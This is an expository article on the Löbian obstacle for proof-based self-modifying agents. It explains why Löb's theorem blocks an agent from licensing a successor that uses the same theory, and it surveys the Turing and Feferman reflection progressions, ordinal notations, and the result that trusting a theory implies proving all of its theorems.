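# Why licensing a successor calls for descending rather than ascending chains of theories

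## Agents that act on proof, and what they must believe about their successors

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in mathematical logic that affects self-modifying programs that act only on proof. Before such a program does anything, it must prove from fixed axioms that the act will turn out well. This includes building another program or rewriting its own code, so it must prove that a successor will behave well before creating it. If the successor also acts only on proof, the natural argument for its good behaviour relies on the claim that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the parent from proving that claim when both programs reason from the same axioms.

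Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI. They call agents "tiling" if they approve successors much like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

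The underlying limit dates to 1931, when Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. Alan Turing, and later Solomon Feferman, studied what happens when a theory's consistency is added as a new axiom and the step is repeated. This gives a sequence T, T+1, T+2 and so on, in which each theory proves the consistency of those below it. An agent can use this sequence to license successors, but each successor must then use a weaker theory than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked instead for endless sequences in which each theory justifies trust in the next.

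### Theories, proofs and truth

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe how zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication work on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They also include the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n+1 has it whenever n does. Induction consists of one axiom for each property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given statement is one of them. PA is usually the base theory, which sets the minimum strength that any successor should have.

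A proof is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking one is mechanical. Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof in such a way that a program can convert between the expression and its number. "S proves φ" then becomes "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ in S", which arithmetic can express because checking p is a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes the usual coding and notes that its details hardly matter so long as it is mechanical. Agents need this coding because it lets a program whose axioms concern only numbers reason about the proofs that another program might find.

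The later argument depends heavily on the form of the sentences an agent proves. Three forms matter, and each consists of quantifiers over numbers followed by a statement a computer can check once it has those numbers.

| Class | Form | An example about numbers | An example about proofs or programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an n such that … | some odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors | PA proves φ |
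| Π1 | for all n, … | every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | PA never proves 0 = 1 |
| Π2 | for all m there is an n such that … | above every number there are two primes that differ by two | this program halts on every input |

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because some number n makes the sentence true and checking that n is a finite computation, which PA can formalize. A true Π1 sentence may have no proof in PA, because it covers infinitely many cases and no single case settles it. Goals can be classified the same way. Suppose an agent runs the gates of a reservoir, and the water level at each hour is computable from the gate settings. Then "the reservoir never overflows" is a Π1 sentence, and "whenever the reservoir fills, it later drains" is a Π2 sentence.

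A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, which for arithmetic means that it does not prove 0 = 1. It is sound if it proves only sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, since 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example uses Con(PA), the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". PA does not prove Con(PA), by Gödel's second theorem, so adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory. This theory is unsound because it proves that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1, which is false.

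A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent theory has one. PA with the denial of Con(PA) is consistent, so it has a model, and some element of that model satisfies the formula "x codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1". This element cannot be an ordinary number such as 0 or 1, because for each ordinary number PA proves by calculation that it codes no such proof. The model must therefore contain further elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. Logicians call such a model nonstandard, and they call the ordinary numbers the standard model.

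The difference between consistency and soundness matters in practice for an agent. Suppose the reservoir agent's theory is consistent but unsound, and the agent proves from it that the water will have drained away by some hour. Every step of the proof may be valid even though that hour exists only in nonstandard models and the water never drains. Because the theory is consistent, the agent will never derive a contradiction that exposes the mistake.

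Two properties lie between consistency and soundness. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. This is the same as proving no false Σ1 sentence, because the negation of a true Π1 sentence is a false Σ1 sentence. PA with the negation of Con(PA) is consistent but not 1-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Goodstein's theorem is a true Π2 sentence about sequences that start from any number and follow a fixed rule. Most of these sequences grow enormously, but the theorem states that all of them eventually reach 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. It remains unprovable even if every true Π1 sentence is added to PA as an axiom. PA with the false claim that some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0 is therefore 1-consistent but not 2-consistent.

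For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA does not prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof, because that statement is Con(PA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses this formula to show that proving every instance of a claim is different from proving the claim.

### The rule of action

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G and a theory T. For an act b, let Safe(b) be the sentence "if the agent performs b, then either G is achieved or nothing of importance changes". The agent performs b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T. The clause about nothing changing allows the agent to make harmless moves and ensures that it can always do nothing.

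The rule guarantees that whatever the agent does has a proof behind it, but the agent may still search for proofs badly and miss a good act that exists. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile, uses a similar rule.

The designers can trust such an agent because its actions have proofs in T and the theorems of T are true. Both conditions are needed. The designers check the first by reading the code, and for the second they rely on their own confidence in T, which for PA is about as high as confidence gets. T does not need to prove its own soundness here, because the designers are reasoning from outside it.

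### Licensing a successor, step by step

Suppose the agent considers building a successor that acts by the same rule but uses a theory S. A license is a proof in T that building the successor is acceptable. The parent could in principle prove each of the successor's possible acts safe one at a time, but that would defeat the purpose of building a successor that is faster, searches better, or sees things the parent has not yet seen. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to approve the successor without working out exactly what it will do. They call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. To meet it, the parent must reason about all the acts the successor might take, without considering any particular one.

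The natural argument goes like this.

1. The parent inspects the successor's code and proves in T that the successor performs an act b only if S proves Safe(b).
2. The parent concludes that if S proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
3. It follows that every act the successor performs either brings about G or changes nothing of importance.
4. The parent also proves, from the code and from what it knows of the surroundings, that if the successor never acts at all then nothing of importance changes.
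5. So building the successor either brings about G or changes nothing of importance. This is Safe(b) for the act of building, and the rule of action allows the parent to go ahead.

The first and fourth steps are claims about how a program runs, which T is well suited to proving. The third and fifth are ordinary logic. The second step, however, goes from the existence of a proof of a statement to the truth of that statement. Reading the code more carefully cannot justify this inference, because the code determines only which proofs the successor looks for and what it does when it finds one.

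To take that step the parent needs to have the soundness of S available as a theorem of its own theory. A single sentence cannot express it. Soundness means that everything provable is true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all the sentences of arithmetic. Logicians get round this with a schema, an axiom pattern with one instance for each formula. The soundness schema for S contains, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

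for every x, if S proves φ of x, then φ holds of x.

Logicians call the soundness schema for S uniform reflection. If φ(x) is "x is the sum of four squares", for instance, the axiom is "for every x, if S proves that x is the sum of four squares, then it is". Writers in this field say, as shorthand, that T trusts S when T proves every instance of the schema. The licensing argument needs only the instance in which φ is Safe. T might therefore trust S only for some sentences, such as the Π1 ones, and this partial trust is much easier to supply.

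The same gap appears in a different design. Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, published a year after the tiling paper, studies an agent that weighs probabilities. The agent has a simple fallback policy, such as "do nothing", and a clever component that its designers do not fully trust. The component may propose a different act, but must attach a formal proof that the act has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof, takes the proposed act if the proof is valid, and otherwise follows the fallback.

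When this agent considers a rewrite, Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove two background facts. The first is that the rewrite's expected utility is the average, over what the new version might observe next, of the utility of what it then does. The second is that the new version's fallback policy is at least as good as the old one. The agent must then show that the new version always does at least as well as its own fallback. If the clever component fails to produce a valid proof, the new version follows the fallback, so the two do equally well. If it produces one, there is a proof that the chosen act is at least as good as the fallback, and the agent has to conclude that the act really is at least as good. This is the same inference as the second step of the earlier argument. Assigning probabilities to states of the environment does not remove the difficulty, which lies in inferring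 that a statement is true from the existence of a proof of it.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the parent is only trying to repeat its designers' argument for building it. The designers could simply assert that the theory's theorems are true, but the parent has to prove it.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A consistent theory T that contains elementary arithmetic cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema. The instance for the formula 0 = 1 is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is refutable, this instance amounts to Con(T), and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T does not prove Con(T).

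That would be no great loss if only the instance about 0 = 1 were missing, since an agent has no use for it. Perhaps T could still vouch for its own proofs about reservoirs? Löb's theorem closes this way out. It grew from a question that Leon Henkin put in 1952, about a sentence equivalent to its own provability: is it provable, or true, or neither? Löb answered that it is provable, and his paper contained a more general result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates that Löb credited the generalisation to the anonymous referee, who was Henkin himself. In its general form, for any sentence A:

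if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

Every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A" is true, because PA is sound. But PA proves such a sentence only when it already proves A.

The proof is short. Write □A for "T proves A" and an arrow for "if … then". Löb isolated the facts about provability that the argument needs, and there are three of them:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A. Given an actual proof, T can verify it by calculation.
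- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Provable sentences can be chained together.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A. This is fact (a), carried out inside T.

The argument also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) there is a sentence B such that T proves B equivalent to C applied to B's own number. People often gloss B as a sentence that talks about itself, though all the lemma strictly supplies is the equivalence. Choose for C(x) the formula "if T proves the sentence with number x, then A". The lemma yields a B for which T proves

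B ↔ (□B → A).

Suppose now that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. B → (□B → A). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(B → (□B → A)), by (a) from line 1.
3. □B → □(□B → A), by (b) from line 2.
4. □B → (□□B → □A), by (b) again, inside line 3.
5. □B → □□B, by (c).
6. □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → A, from line 6 and the supposition that □A → A.
8. B, because line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
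9. □B, by (a) from line 8.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the supposition only once, at line 7. The first six lines hold for any A, even a false one, so T always proves that if B is provable then so is A. T ordinarily can't prove that if A is provable then A holds, but if it can for a particular A, that sentence is a theorem four lines later. Taking A to be 0 = 1 in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second theorem as a special case, which says that if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1.

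### Where the argument for a successor stops

Suppose parent and successor both use T. The second step of the licensing argument requires T to prove that, for every act b, if T proves Safe(b) then Safe(b). Löb's theorem is stated for a single sentence, but it extends to this general claim. If T proves the sentence "every act is safe", then T proves Safe(b) for each b, and T can prove this fact about itself. So if T also proves the general claim, it proves "if T proves that every act is safe, then every act is safe". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every act is safe.

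The parent can therefore prove the instance of soundness it needs only if it can already prove, without that instance, the conclusion it wants.

The consequence looks even stranger in Fallenstein and Soares's version, where the agent must prove that an act is at least as good as the fallback. If T proved that its own proofs of such comparisons are correct, for any act and any observation, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every available act is at least as good as the fallback in every situation. The fallback policy, which was chosen because it was safe, would then be provably the worst policy possible. If T is right about the world, it does not prove this, so it cannot prove that those proofs are correct, and the agent cannot license the rewrite.

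The diagonal lemma lets us construct a theory that extends an ordinary one and has the soundness schema for itself among its axioms. But that theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. It therefore proves Safe(b) for every b, including the act of opening all the gates at once, and an agent that used it would find a license for any action it considered.

A subtler idea is to express provability differently, since Gödel's second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how one writes the provability formula. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of the denial of φ has a smaller Gödel number. For a consistent theory the variant picks out the same theorems, and the theory can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. An agent that defined its successor's proofs in Rosser's way could therefore prove the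 instance of the soundness schema for 0 = 1, but it could not prove the whole schema. Suppose P(x) is any formula such that T proves P(A) whenever T proves A, as Rosser's formula is for a consistent T, and suppose T also proves P(A) → A for every sentence A. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ not P(L). In T, P(L) implies L by the schema and not P(L) by the equivalence, so T proves not P(L). Then T proves L, and so it also proves P(L), which is a contradiction. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove its own soundness for every sentence under any reasonable definition of provability. By Löb's theorem, under the ordinary definition it can prove P(A) → A only for sentences A that it already proves.

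Löb's theorem rules out one way for a parent to license a successor that uses T. The parent may still license the successor if it can predict its conduct in some other way, for example because the successor's code allows only three gate settings and the parent has proved each of them safe. In such cases, however, the successor brings nothing that the parent had not already worked out. Fallenstein and Soares make the stronger claim that the agent cannot rewrite itself at all, which is right when the parent must rely on the general argument that any proof-seeking successor would need.

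The obstacle also arises when the agent does not modify itself. In the same paper, an act includes the state in which the agent leaves itself, so leaving its code unchanged is also a choice of successor. A proof-based agent that applies its rule consistently therefore has as much trouble approving its own continued operation as approving a new machine.

### What the model is meant to establish

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built their model of the agent to isolate a single difficulty, how to infer that what a successor proves is true, and to make the setting exact enough that a proposed remedy either works or fails. They do not offer the agent as a design for an AI or predict that Löb's theorem will stop anyone from building one.

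Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that agents that reason about the world by formal logic are unrealistic, but they start with them for two reasons. First, logic suits the narrower job of reasoning about source code, and a self-improving system would probably use some form of it to gain very high confidence in a property of its next version. Second, they expect similar difficulties to arise outside formal proof. Their evidence is a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle but, like some proof-based agents, can put off a task forever.

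Later work has moved away from the proof-based setting. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he gave no positive result on that basis. They sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties from one version to the next. Armstrong's point is compatible with the example of Christiano's system, because an agent that never has to infer that a statement is true from its being provable escapes Löb's theorem but may still run into other trouble when it reasons about agents like itself.

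The proof-based problem is a question in logic with a definite answer. The parent needs to prove the soundness schema for its successor's theory. It cannot prove that schema for its own theory, so the two theories must differ.

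## The ascending progressions of Turing and Feferman

PA cannot prove its own soundness schema, but adding the schema to PA as axioms gives a theory that does. PA is sound, so every added axiom is true and the larger theory is sound too. It is also stronger than PA, because it proves Con(PA). An agent reasoning in this larger theory could take the second step of the licensing argument for a successor that reasons in PA.

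Logicians came to this construction while working on incompleteness, the fact that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided. Someone who accepts the axioms of T has every reason to accept Con(T) too, which T does not prove, and can add it as an axiom. The extended theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the step has to be repeated. Franzén (2004) remarks in *Transfinite Progressions* that the idea of repeating it forever arose naturally when Gödel's theorem appeared and still occurs to many non-specialists who think about the theorem. Turing turned the idea into a systematic method in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) describes his aim as overcoming the incompleteness that Gödel had found.

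Each round can express trust in T in one of three ways. The weakest adds only the sentence Con(T). Local reflection adds, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ". Uniform reflection, the soundness schema that the licensing argument needs, covers formulas φ(x) for all values of x at once. Local and uniform reflection differ greatly in what repeating them can achieve, although they look almost the same.

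### Ordinals and their notations

T+1 is T with the soundness schema for T added, T+2 is T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1 added, and so on for every natural number n. T+ω combines the axioms of all these theories. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so each theorem of T+ω is already a theorem of some T+n. T+ω proves the soundness schema for every T+n, but a program can still list its axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies to it too. Adding the soundness schema for T+ω gives T+ω+1, and the process continues from there.

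Indexing the later theories requires numbers that continue past the finite ones. These are the ordinals, which measure the length of well-orderings. A well-ordering arranges things in a line so that every non-empty collection of them has a first member. Nobody can walk down a well-ordering forever, because the places visited would have no first member. The numbers 0, 1, 2, … in their usual order form a well-ordering of length ω. Moving 0 to the far end gives 1, 2, 3, …, 0, which has length ω+1. Listing all the even numbers and then all the odd ones gives length ω+ω, or ω·2. The integers in their usual order are not a well-ordering, since one can count down through the negative numbers forever.

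The ordinals continue past these to ω² (ω copies of ω, one after another), then ω³, ω^ω, and ω^(ω^ω). ε0 is the first ordinal larger than every such tower of ω's. Every ordinal is either 0, a successor such as ω+1, which comes directly after another ordinal, or a limit such as ω or ω², which has no largest ordinal below it.

A program cannot handle an infinite ordinal directly, so it uses a name for the ordinal instead. Turing and Feferman used Stephen Kleene's system O, in which the names, called notations, are natural numbers. There is a notation for 0. If a is a notation for α, then suc(a), which is easy to compute from a, is a notation for α+1. If a program e outputs an endless list of notations, each built up from the one before, then lim(e) is a notation for the limit of the ordinals they name. Each finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many, since many different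 programs list ever larger finite ordinals. No program can decide which numbers are notations, because the answer depends on what programs do over infinitely many inputs.

With ordinals in hand, the general definition has three clauses:

- T+0 is T.
- T+(α+1) is T+α together with the soundness schema for T+α.
- If λ is a limit, T+λ combines all the theories T+α for α below λ.

The same clauses with Con in place of the schema define the consistency progression. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that these clauses, read literally, do not determine what T+ω+1 is. The new axioms of T+ω+1 contain the phrase "T+ω proves φ", which arithmetic can express only through a particular program that lists the axioms of T+ω. There are many such programs, and T may prove different things about them.

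The remedy is to attach theories to notations. The theory at notation a, written T[a], has as axioms those of T and the soundness schema for T[b], for every notation b below a. This definition refers to itself, since it uses the axioms of T[b] to describe those of T[a], but Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies it. We can still write T+α when the choice of notation is fixed or does not matter.

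If T is sound, then T[a] is sound for every genuine notation a. Otherwise there would be a first unsound theory in the progression, but that theory would contain only T and true statements about sound theories, and so would be sound. The argument requires a to be genuine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives an example where it is not. Let e be a program whose first output is suc(lim(e)), the successor of the limit of its own outputs. Then T[lim(e)] includes T[suc(lim(e))], which proves T[lim(e)] consistent. So T[lim(e)] proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent.

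### Turing's theorem and the trick behind it

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω+1 at which even the consistency progression proves that sentence. This seems to overcome Gödel's incompleteness theorems, because Con(PA) and many open problems are Π1 sentences. The proof uses the circular program.

Take Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and suppose for the moment that it is true. Write a program e that, on input n, checks the even numbers up to n. If each of them is the sum of two primes, e outputs the notation for n. If it finds a counterexample, it outputs suc(lim(e)). Since the conjecture is true, e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, … in turn, and lim(e) is a genuine notation for ω. Now reason in the theory T[suc(lim(e))], which has the consistency of T[lim(e)] as an axiom:

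1. Suppose some even number m is a counterexample.
2. Then on input m the program outputs suc(lim(e)), so T[lim(e)] contains all of T[suc(lim(e))].
3. So T[lim(e)] proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts the axiom, so there is no counterexample.

The theory at this notation therefore proves Goldbach's conjecture. The same argument works for any true Π1 sentence.

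We learn nothing about primes this way, because a person given the number suc(lim(e)) has reason to trust the theory attached to it only if the number is a genuine notation, which it is only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The proof doesn't use the consistency axioms for T, T+1, T+2 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia supplement shows that the same trick works at the very bottom, if we describe the axioms of T as "the usual ones, and also 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture fails". If the conjecture is true, this describes exactly the axioms of T, yet the consistency of the theory so described implies the conjecture. In Kleene's system the trick has to wait for stage ω only because each finite ordinal has a single notation, so the choice of notation can't carry any information.

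Turing wrote that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value", and explained that a proof of Fermat's last theorem obtained in this way would really assume it. He had also hoped to rank theorems by depth, with those needing larger ordinals counting as deeper. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, explain why the completeness theorem makes this ranking fail. The consistency of a theory very far up the progression is itself a true Π1 sentence, so the theory at some notation for ω+1 already proves it. How much a theory in the progression can prove depends far more on its notation than on its height.

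Turing suggested a partial solution, which was to fix one notation system in advance and give up on reaching every true Π1 sentence. Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev later took this approach, under which height does measure strength. For example, Walsh reports that if one starts from a weak arithmetic called EA+ and adds consistency statements along the standard notations, PA has ordinal ε0 and PA + Con(PA) has ordinal ε0·2. The value for PA agrees with Gerhard Gentzen's work in the 1930s, which proved the consistency of PA by induction along ε0, the ordinal that logicians call the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA.

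No one has a general definition of the well-behaved notations. Low computational complexity is not enough to define them, because Georg Kreisel found a very simple ordering for which Turing's trick still works. Given a Π1 sentence, arrange the numbers in their usual order up to the first counterexample and backwards after it. If the sentence is true, the arrangement is 0, 1, 2, …, of length ω. If it is false, the arrangement contains an endless descent. Assuming that induction works along this ordering therefore implies the sentence. If the sentence is Con(T) for a consistent theory T, induction along an ordering of length ω is enough to prove T consistent. Beklemishev and Pakhomov tried restricting notations to orderings that finite automata can recognise, and concluded that this did not solve the problem either.

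### From Π1 sentences to all of arithmetic

Turing hoped that repeating local reflection through the ordinals would prove every true Π2 sentence, not only the true Π1 sentences, but it does not. Feferman (1962) settled the question in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*. As *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) restates his result, iterating either consistency or local reflection from PA can prove exactly the sentences that follow from PA and all true Π1 sentences.

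Local reflection adds so little because of the form of its axioms, "if T[b] proves φ, then φ". If T[b] does not prove φ, then "T[b] does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from it. If T[b] does prove φ, then φ is already a theorem, and the axiom follows from φ. So the progression never goes beyond the consequences of PA and the true Π1 sentences. A Σ2 formula can define the set of these consequences, but no Σ2 formula defines the set of true Π2 sentences. Some true Π2 sentence must therefore be missing, and Goodstein's theorem is one.

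One round of uniform reflection is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0, and PA can also prove that all these proofs exist. But PA cannot infer "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0" from "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". This inference is an instance of the soundness schema for PA, so PA+1 can make it. Local reflection covers provable claims only one at a time and does not combine them into a general statement.

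Uniform reflection is close to the ω-rule, a rule of inference that no finite reasoner can follow. The ω-rule permits one to conclude "for all n, φ(n)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), .... Joseph Shoenfield showed in 1959 that PA with this rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic, even if a program must be able to generate the premises' proofs. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes how Feferman used that result, simulating applications of the rule by repeating uniform reflection along a carefully selected notation. He concluded that when each round adds the full soundness schema, every true sentence of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has, is a theorem of PA[a] for some notation a. The ordinals he needed all lie below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

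His proof was hard, and few people know it. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a short one. It works with any computable ordering of numbers that PA can prove to be linear, whether or not PA can prove it to be a well-ordering. Given a sentence φ, the proof goes as follows.

1. Build an ordering L that is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true. One way is to have a program search systematically for a refutation of φ. The search branches, and some branch goes on forever only if φ is false. Flattening the tree of branches into a line gives L.
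2. PA proves φ once it may use induction along L, that is, once it has the principle that a property holds all along L if it holds at each point whenever it holds at all earlier points.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along L, with one extra point added at the end, proves induction along L.

The third step uses Löb's theorem to prove the claim that the theory at a point a proves induction up to each point b below a. Suppose PA proves this claim. Then PA proves that the theory at b proves induction up to c, for every c below b. The theory at a has the soundness schema for the theory at b, so it proves that induction up to c holds for every c below b, and therefore proves induction up to b. So if PA proves the claim, the claim is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves the claim.

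Pakhomov and colleagues also found how many rounds are necessary. Their answer depends on how many alternating quantifiers the sentence has. A Π3 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z …", and a Π5 sentence has two more quantifiers in the same pattern. The lengths that suffice are these:

| True sentences | Along any computable ordering | Along Kleene's notations |
|---|---|---|
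| Π1 | finite | ω+1 |
| Π3 | ω+1 | ω²+1 |
| Π5 | ω²+1 | ω³+1 |
| Π(2n+1) | ω^n+1 | ω^(n+1)+1 |

Finite lengths suffice in the first row because a program can define an ordering that has only a few members but would grow endlessly if a counterexample were found, and PA cannot prove that it has only a few. Kleene's notations do not allow this construction.

The bounds for computable orderings are sharp, since no theory obtained along an ordering of length ω^n or less proves every true Π(2n) sentence. The reason is similar to why Turing's hope for local reflection failed. All these theories lie inside a single theory, obtained by repeating reflection ω^n times along the standard notation and then adding all true Σ(2n) sentences. A Σ(2n) formula can define the set of theorems of that theory, but not the set of true Π(2n) sentences. For Kleene's notations, every true sentence of arithmetic is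 proved by a theory at some notation for an ordinal below ω^ω, which greatly improves on Feferman's bound. No smaller ordinal works for all sentences, because for each ordinal below ω^ω there is a truth that no theory at a notation for that ordinal proves.

The researchers see a bound of this kind as a problem for Turing's idea of depth. If every truth of arithmetic appears before ω^ω, the least ordinal at which a sentence appears cannot measure how strong the sentence is. The new proof is also as circular as Turing's when used as a source of knowledge, because L is a well-ordering only if φ is true, and anyone who wants to trust the theories along L has to know that L is a well-ordering.

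### Routes through the notations

Turing's theorem supplies a different notation for each true Π1 sentence, and no single notation can serve for all of them. If one did, a program could list the true Π1 sentences by listing the theorems of the theory at that notation, which is impossible. One could instead fix a single route upwards at the start, hoping to find every truth along it eventually. Logicians call such a route a path through O. It contains one notation for every ordinal that has any, and each notation on it builds on those below.

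Feferman showed that repeating uniform reflection along some paths proves every truth of arithmetic. Walsh adds that finding such a path is harder than finding the truths of arithmetic. In the same year, Feferman and Clifford Spector proved that along other paths, any progression that meets some natural conditions leaves a true Π1 sentence unproved, as Kreisel reports in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions*. Their result covers every path with a Π11 definition, that is, one of the form "for every set of numbers, …" followed by a condition in ordinary arithmetic. Such paths exist, and they run through every ordinal that has a notation.

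A better choice of axioms would not avoid this failure. *Progressions of theories*, a post on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, notes that the Feferman–Spector result holds however one defines the theories, whereas the completeness theorems depend on contrived definitions of the axioms. Roughly, if the theories along a path with a Π11 definition proved every true Π1 sentence, all the proofs would occur below a single notation on the path. The theory at that notation would then prove every true Π1 sentence, which no theory with listable axioms can do.

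### Which theories vouch for which

The completeness theorems concern the truths that some theory in a progression proves. For an agent, the more important question is for which theories a given theory proves the soundness schema, and a clever choice of notations does not change the answer. Fix one sequence of notations and suppose that T is sound. By definition, T+α includes the soundness schema for every T+β with β below α. By Löb's theorem, it does not prove the schema for itself. It also does not prove the schema for any theory above it. If γ is larger than α, then T+γ contains every axiom of T+α, and T+α proves this. If T+α proved that T+γ is consistent, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

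T+3 proves the consistency of T+2, T+1 and T, and T+ω proves the consistency of every T+n, but T proves the consistency of none of them. A parent that relies on such proofs to trust its successor can therefore license only a successor whose theory is lower in the progression. Since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, the line of successors must be finite too.

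## Moving up the progression: a successor stronger than its parent

An agent that uses PA may have good reason to want a successor that uses PA+1. Suppose the reservoir's outlet opens only when a Goodstein sequence, starting from a sensor's reading, reaches 0. PA proves that the outlet opens for each individual reading, and PA+1 also proves it for all readings at once. A successor that uses PA+1 could therefore rely on the outlet before seeing any reading, unlike its parent.

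To license this successor by the general argument, the parent would have to prove in PA the soundness schema for PA+1. PA cannot do this, since no theory in the progression proves even the consistency of a theory above it. A more general obstacle applies to any two theories, even outside a progression.

### Trust implies containment

For any two theories T and S, if T proves the soundness schema for S, then T proves every theorem of S.

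1. Suppose S proves φ. Then some number p codes a proof of φ in S.
2. Checking that p codes such a proof is a finite calculation. T can carry it out, so T proves "S proves φ".
3. T also proves "if S proves φ, then φ", which is an instance of the schema.
4. So T proves φ.

A parent that trusts its successor's theory in this sense must therefore use a theory at least as strong. If PA trusted PA+1, PA would prove Con(PA), because PA+1 does. PA likewise cannot trust any theory that proves even one sentence PA does not.

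The lemma does not require either theory to be sound. The four steps above need only that T proves the results of correct calculations, and every theory containing basic arithmetic does, even if it also proves falsehoods. A shorter argument does assume that T is sound: if T is true of the ordinary numbers, then so is "if S proves φ, then φ", and so φ is true whenever S proves it. But this shows only that φ is true, not that T proves it.

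An unsound theory can prove the soundness schema for another unsound theory without contradiction. Let σ be the false sentence "PA+1 is inconsistent". Let S be PA with σ as an extra axiom, and let T be PA+1 with σ as an extra axiom. Both are consistent, since PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. T proves the soundness schema for S by the following argument. If S proves φ(x), then PA proves "if σ, then φ(x)". PA+1 proves the soundness schema for PA, so T can conclude that if σ holds then φ(x) holds, and σ is an axiom of T. A parent using T could therefore license a successor using S by a valid proof, but the license would not show that the successor's proofs lead to true conclusions, since both theories prove σ.

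The licensing argument needs the schema only for Safe(b), and the four steps work for each instance separately. If T proves "for every act b, if S proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", then T proves Safe(b) for every act b that S proves safe. So a successor trusted only about safety might prove more than its parent about prime numbers, but it could not prove the safety of any act whose safety the parent could not prove. In particular, PA could not license a successor to rely on the reservoir's outlet for every reading unless PA itself proved that this was safe.

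The parent's proofs would not need to be much longer than the successor's. To turn the successor's proof p into one of its own, the parent verifies p, adds one instance of the schema and draws one inference. The length of the verification is at most polynomial in the length of p. A successor licensed in this way may still be useful because it runs faster, searches better or observes more, but the strength of its axioms gives it no advantage.

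### Trust in consistency alone

Containment can fail if the parent proves only that its successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the parent uses PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom, and the successor uses PA with the negation of Con(PA). PA can formalize the proof of Gödel's second theorem, so it proves that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA). The parent has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that PA does not prove Con(PA). A theory fails to prove a sentence exactly when adding the sentence's negation leaves it consistent, so the parent proves that the successor's theory is consistent.

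Yet the successor's theory proves the false statement "PA is inconsistent". The parent's theory does not prove this, because it is consistent and proves that PA is consistent.

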